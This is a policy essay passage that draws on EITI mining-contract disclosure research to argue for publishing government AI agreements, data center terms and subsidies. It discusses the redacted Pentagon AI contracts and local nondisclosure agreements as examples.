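Publication had more mixed results in Guyana. The government published the 2016 Stabroek agreement in December 2017, which let outside economists estimate how little the country would receive compared with others. The agreement has stayed in force, but Guyana wrote tougher terms into its new model contract, so publication may have helped more with later contracts than with this one.

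The third possible benefit is that officials behave better because they expect scrutiny. A minister may refuse a bribe to grant a ten-year tax holiday if newspapers will print the clause. This effect could be the largest, but it's the hardest to observe because nobody sees the bad contracts that ministers decide not to sign.

### What the studies found

The best evidence that disclosure changes companies' behavior is about payments. European and Canadian laws passed in the 2010s made many oil, gas and mining companies publish what they pay each government, project by project. Some of their competitors in the same countries faced no such rule. Thomas Rauter's *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad* (2020) compares the two groups before and after the rules took effect.

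The disclosing companies increased their payments to host governments relative to their competitors. They also invested less and obtained fewer licenses. The effects were stronger for companies more exposed to public shaming, which suggests that fear of bad publicity was part of the reason.

Whether a host state gains overall depends on who takes the projects that disclosing companies give up. Suppose a state gets $100 million a year from these companies. If they pay 10% more per project but their projects shrink by 10%, it gets

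$100 million × 1.1 × 0.9 = $99 million.

The state benefits if a competitor develops the rest on decent terms, but it may lose if that competitor is more willing to pay bribes. A disclosure rule therefore works best when it covers every company that might bid, which a host state can ensure by making publication a condition of its licenses.

Studies disagree on whether EITI helps its members. *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) examined the first 16 countries that met EITI's rules. On most measures of governance and economic development, these countries did no better than they had before, or than other countries. *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe, 2017) found that corruption tended to get worse over time in mineral-rich countries, and that EITI membership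 offset some of this.

Villar and Papyrakis (2017) compared Zambia after it joined EITI with a "synthetic" Zambia, a weighted average of similar countries that had followed much the same path before Zambia joined. They concluded that EITI had reduced corruption. This method suits the question better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the study covers only one country, and something else may have changed in Zambia at the same time.

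The studies use different comparisons and rely heavily on ratings of how corrupt a country seems. These ratings are crude, and EITI can improve or worsen them. A report that exposes missing money may make a country look more corrupt even as stealing becomes harder there. Governments also choose to join, and those that do may already be reforming or may want to please donors. The most reasonable reading seems to be that EITI has a modest benefit in some countries. The studies provide even less evidence about publishing contracts, which EITI has required only since 2021.

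Two cases show how publication can work when someone follows it up. Cameroon officially exported 22 kilograms of gold in 2023, but the United Arab Emirates recorded more than 15 tonnes arriving from Cameroon that year. An EITI report compared the two figures, and the mining ministry responded with new controls on small-scale gold mining. In Liberia, suspicious transactions in an EITI report led to an audit of all mining payments from 2018 to 2025. Both examples come from EITI's own progress report, which naturally features successes, and neither proves that a government recovered any money.

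### Secrecy, unread documents and better terms for rivals

Companies often object that contracts contain commercial secrets. They can, such as geological data or the price in a sale still being negotiated. A royalty rate is rarely secret, because competitors can usually learn it from industry databases, former employees or shared projects. Rio Tinto, one of the world's largest mining companies, had published all its contracts with host governments by 2020. ICMM's members, which include many other large miners, promised in December 2021 to publish new contracts wherever the law allows. A tax clause is unlikely to be a vital secret when so many large competitors publish theirs.

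Eighteen countries have told EITI about legal barriers to publishing contracts. Papua New Guinea's mining law has confidentiality rules, and its constitution has an exemption for trade secrets. A government can avoid creating a new barrier by including one sentence in the contract that allows it to publish the whole text.

A second objection is that nobody reads the documents. The Dominican Republic puts all its mining contracts online, but people who live near the mines often have poor internet connections, and the contracts are hard for anyone without legal training to understand. Mongolia's database of more than 950 contracts is searchable in English, though most of the documents are only in Mongolian.

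This is a good argument for making published contracts easier to understand. Ghana's petroleum register provides a summary of the main points and a map of the fields alongside the full documents. Most people will never read the contracts, but they can benefit if a few competent readers do. In 2025, a study carried out through Guinea's EITI process estimated that the Simandou iron ore project would bring the government $850 million to $1.7 billion a year at full production before 2035. The government published the revised agreements for part of the project that December, so economists anywhere can now check such estimates against the actual terms.

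The objection that companies will learn each other's best terms is more serious. If one company pays 3% and another pays 5%, the second will ask for 3%. The government can answer that the first company's deposit was poorer or riskier, if that is true. Over time, expecting such requests may make the government more reluctant to give special deals. This is usually good for the treasury, but the government may also refuse a concession that a difficult project needs.

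Publishing prices can also weaken competition when there are only a few sellers. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers charged, hoping customers would shop around. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) attributes the rise to weaker competition, because each company could see immediately when another offered a discount.

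This danger is greater in access deals than in mining because a ministry that wants a frontier model has perhaps half a dozen serious suppliers, while a mining ministry sells to companies from many countries. Suppose a firm normally charges $10 million a year but is willing to charge a small country $6 million. If it has to publish the price, nine other customers may demand the same discount, which would cost the firm $36 million a year. It will probably keep the price at $10 million. Governments should therefore publish safety terms and permitted uses immediately, but could keep access prices confidential for a year or two. In the meantime, they could share prices privately with each other, though a firm that expected this might still refuse discounts.

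### What the public can read about AI agreements

| Agreement | What is public |
|---|---|
| Britain with Anthropic and with OpenAI; Australia with Anthropic | The text of each memorandum |
| Chile with OpenAI | Announcements and news reports |
| OpenAI's data center project in the UAE | An announcement with no price, duration or penalty for delay |
| US Defense Department with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Redacted contract documents, released after a lawsuit |

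The most complete published texts are those of non-binding agreements. British citizens can read the full text of a memorandum that no court would enforce, while the terms of a gigawatt data center remain private. Laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but the frameworks don't show what a firm has promised a particular government.

The American contracts are the most informative example because the public can compare what the government announced with what it signed. In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (2025) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It described their purpose only in broad terms, such as using AI agents for national security work. The Intercept, an American news site, then sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained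 more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the deals went well beyond a sale of software. All four firms agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and all four contracts provide for information to flow both ways between the firm and the military. A change to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, lets the company place engineers inside the military, including with combatant commands. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of that document. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but that may not mean much, since the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

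A clause describing models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request, led to a dispute about which document was the contract. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the clause was the signed version, then told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the wording came from an early draft, which the company had rejected. The Defense Department agreed that no active contract contained the phrase.

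OpenAI may well be right, but the department had not produced the correct document when The Intercept published its article in September, and the equivalent passage in the February contract was redacted. An official register with the signed text and every amendment, like the one EITI requires for mines, would have let anyone check OpenAI's claim in minutes.

Publishing selected passages did not work much better. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department of War for classified networks at the end of February, and critics quickly asked whether it allowed surveillance of Americans. The company and the department added wording within days, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* reproduces some of it. According to Axios, the added text bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,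 said that intelligence agencies would not use the company's services.

Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the provision on intelligence agencies was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral observer. A former Pentagon official thought the word "intentionally" left far too much leeway. With the whole agreement, readers could have checked whether the provision was there and judged from the definitions and exceptions how much leeway the word left. OpenAI gained little trust by publishing only selected passages, which supports EITI's warning about partial disclosure.

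### Secrecy around data centers

Local governments often know details about a planned data center that they have promised not to share with residents. A developer typically approaches a county under a code name and asks officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before revealing which company will use the site, how much water the data center needs or what tax breaks the developer wants. Researchers led by the sociologist Eric Bonds at the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers.

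The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret. *The Oregonian* had asked for the figures, and the district attorney had told the city to release them. The city argued that they were a trade secret, but gave up in December 2022 after 13 months. The figures showed that Google's data centers had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents might have accepted that in return for the tax revenue, but they couldn't judge the tradeoff without knowing how much water Google used.

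Developers have a legitimate reason for secrecy at the start. If landowners learn that one of the world's richest companies wants their land, they will raise the price, and a rival may try to buy the site first. That reason disappears once the developer has bought the land or secured an option on it. A non-disclosure agreement could therefore expire on that date, or at least 60 days before any public vote, whichever comes first. It should never cover subsidies or the use of public water and power.

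OpenAI's November 2026 promise to avoid nondisclosure agreements, except to protect secrets and security, is a step forward. A county can make the promise more reliable by refusing to sign any agreement that lacks an end date or a list of the protected facts. A county that does this alone may lose the project to a less demanding neighbor, so a state law would work better. It would also spare officials from arguing the point with every developer.

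### An equivalent of EITI for AI

No equivalent of EITI appears to exist for agreements between governments and AI firms. In February 2025, the OECD launched a voluntary framework for AI developers to report how they manage risk, but it covers their general practices, not their government contracts. The European Union requires data centers above a certain size to report their energy and water use, but it publishes totals by country rather than figures for each site.

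A new body could copy EITI's national groups of officials, companies and civil society. It would need a different list of disclosures, because an AI agreement may involve no payment to the state.

| What to publish | What a government could withhold |
|---|---|
| Contracts and memoranda, with annexes and amendments | Details of military operations and intelligence methods |
| Tax breaks, cheap land and discounted power | Nothing after signing |
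| Each data center's yearly power and water use | Floor plans and security arrangements |
| Which public data the firm receives, for what purpose and for how long | The records themselves |
| Safety terms and whether the firm met them | Security flaws, until the firm fixes them, with a time limit |
| Prices for access to models | Recent prices, for up to two years |
| The owners of data centers and their land | Home addresses and similar personal details |

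Governments should probably publish subsidies first. Security doesn't require keeping them secret, and other governments can use the figures immediately. If ten regions are competing for the same data center, each would like to know whether a rival really made the last offer the developer cited.

The body could also copy EITI's original method of collecting the same number from both sides of a transaction. A data center's owner would report how much water it used, and the utility would report how much it supplied. A firm would list the datasets it received from a health ministry, and the ministry would list those it sent. Differences will often have innocent causes, such as different accounting years, but a large one can be revealing, as with Cameroon's gold exports.

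Security is a stronger reason for secrecy in AI than in mining. A published list of controls on who can copy a model could help someone steal it, and an adversary would learn something from knowing exactly which tasks an army uses AI for. Neither risk justifies keeping a whole contract secret. The US government could publish a contract's value, its general permitted uses and the existence of an oversight procedure without revealing any target, and it could probably publish most of the procedure too.

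Officials will be tempted to call embarrassing passages sensitive. A good rule would let them withhold only specific passages and require a reason and a review date for each. Someone outside the ministry, such as the national auditor, should read the full text and confirm that the reasons are true. EITI already requires governments to explain why they have not published a contract, though for AI contracts it would have to relax its ban on redactions.

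Winning political support for disclosure is harder than drafting the rules. Many governments joined EITI partly to reassure donors and investors, and no comparable group is pressing them to publish AI contracts. The United States, home to most frontier AI firms, has left EITI. Burkina Faso's exit shows that a voluntary body can also lose a member by criticizing that member's politics.

But the new body would not need every powerful state to join. A small government that demanded publication alone might lose the deal, but if 20 governments agreed to publish their AI contracts, a firm that insisted on secrecy would have to give up all 20 customers. Rauter's results suggest applying the rule to every supplier, whether American, Chinese or European, so that firms that insist on secrecy cannot take business from those that publish.

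Governments could start smaller, with a public website like ResourceContracts.org that collects AI contracts and memoranda. It would need a few staff but no treaty, and no permission from the firms for contracts without a confidentiality clause. Governments could post the British and Australian memoranda on the first day. The site would become far more useful once they added the binding contracts that follow such memoranda, since those contain the prices, remedies and limits that other ministries most need.
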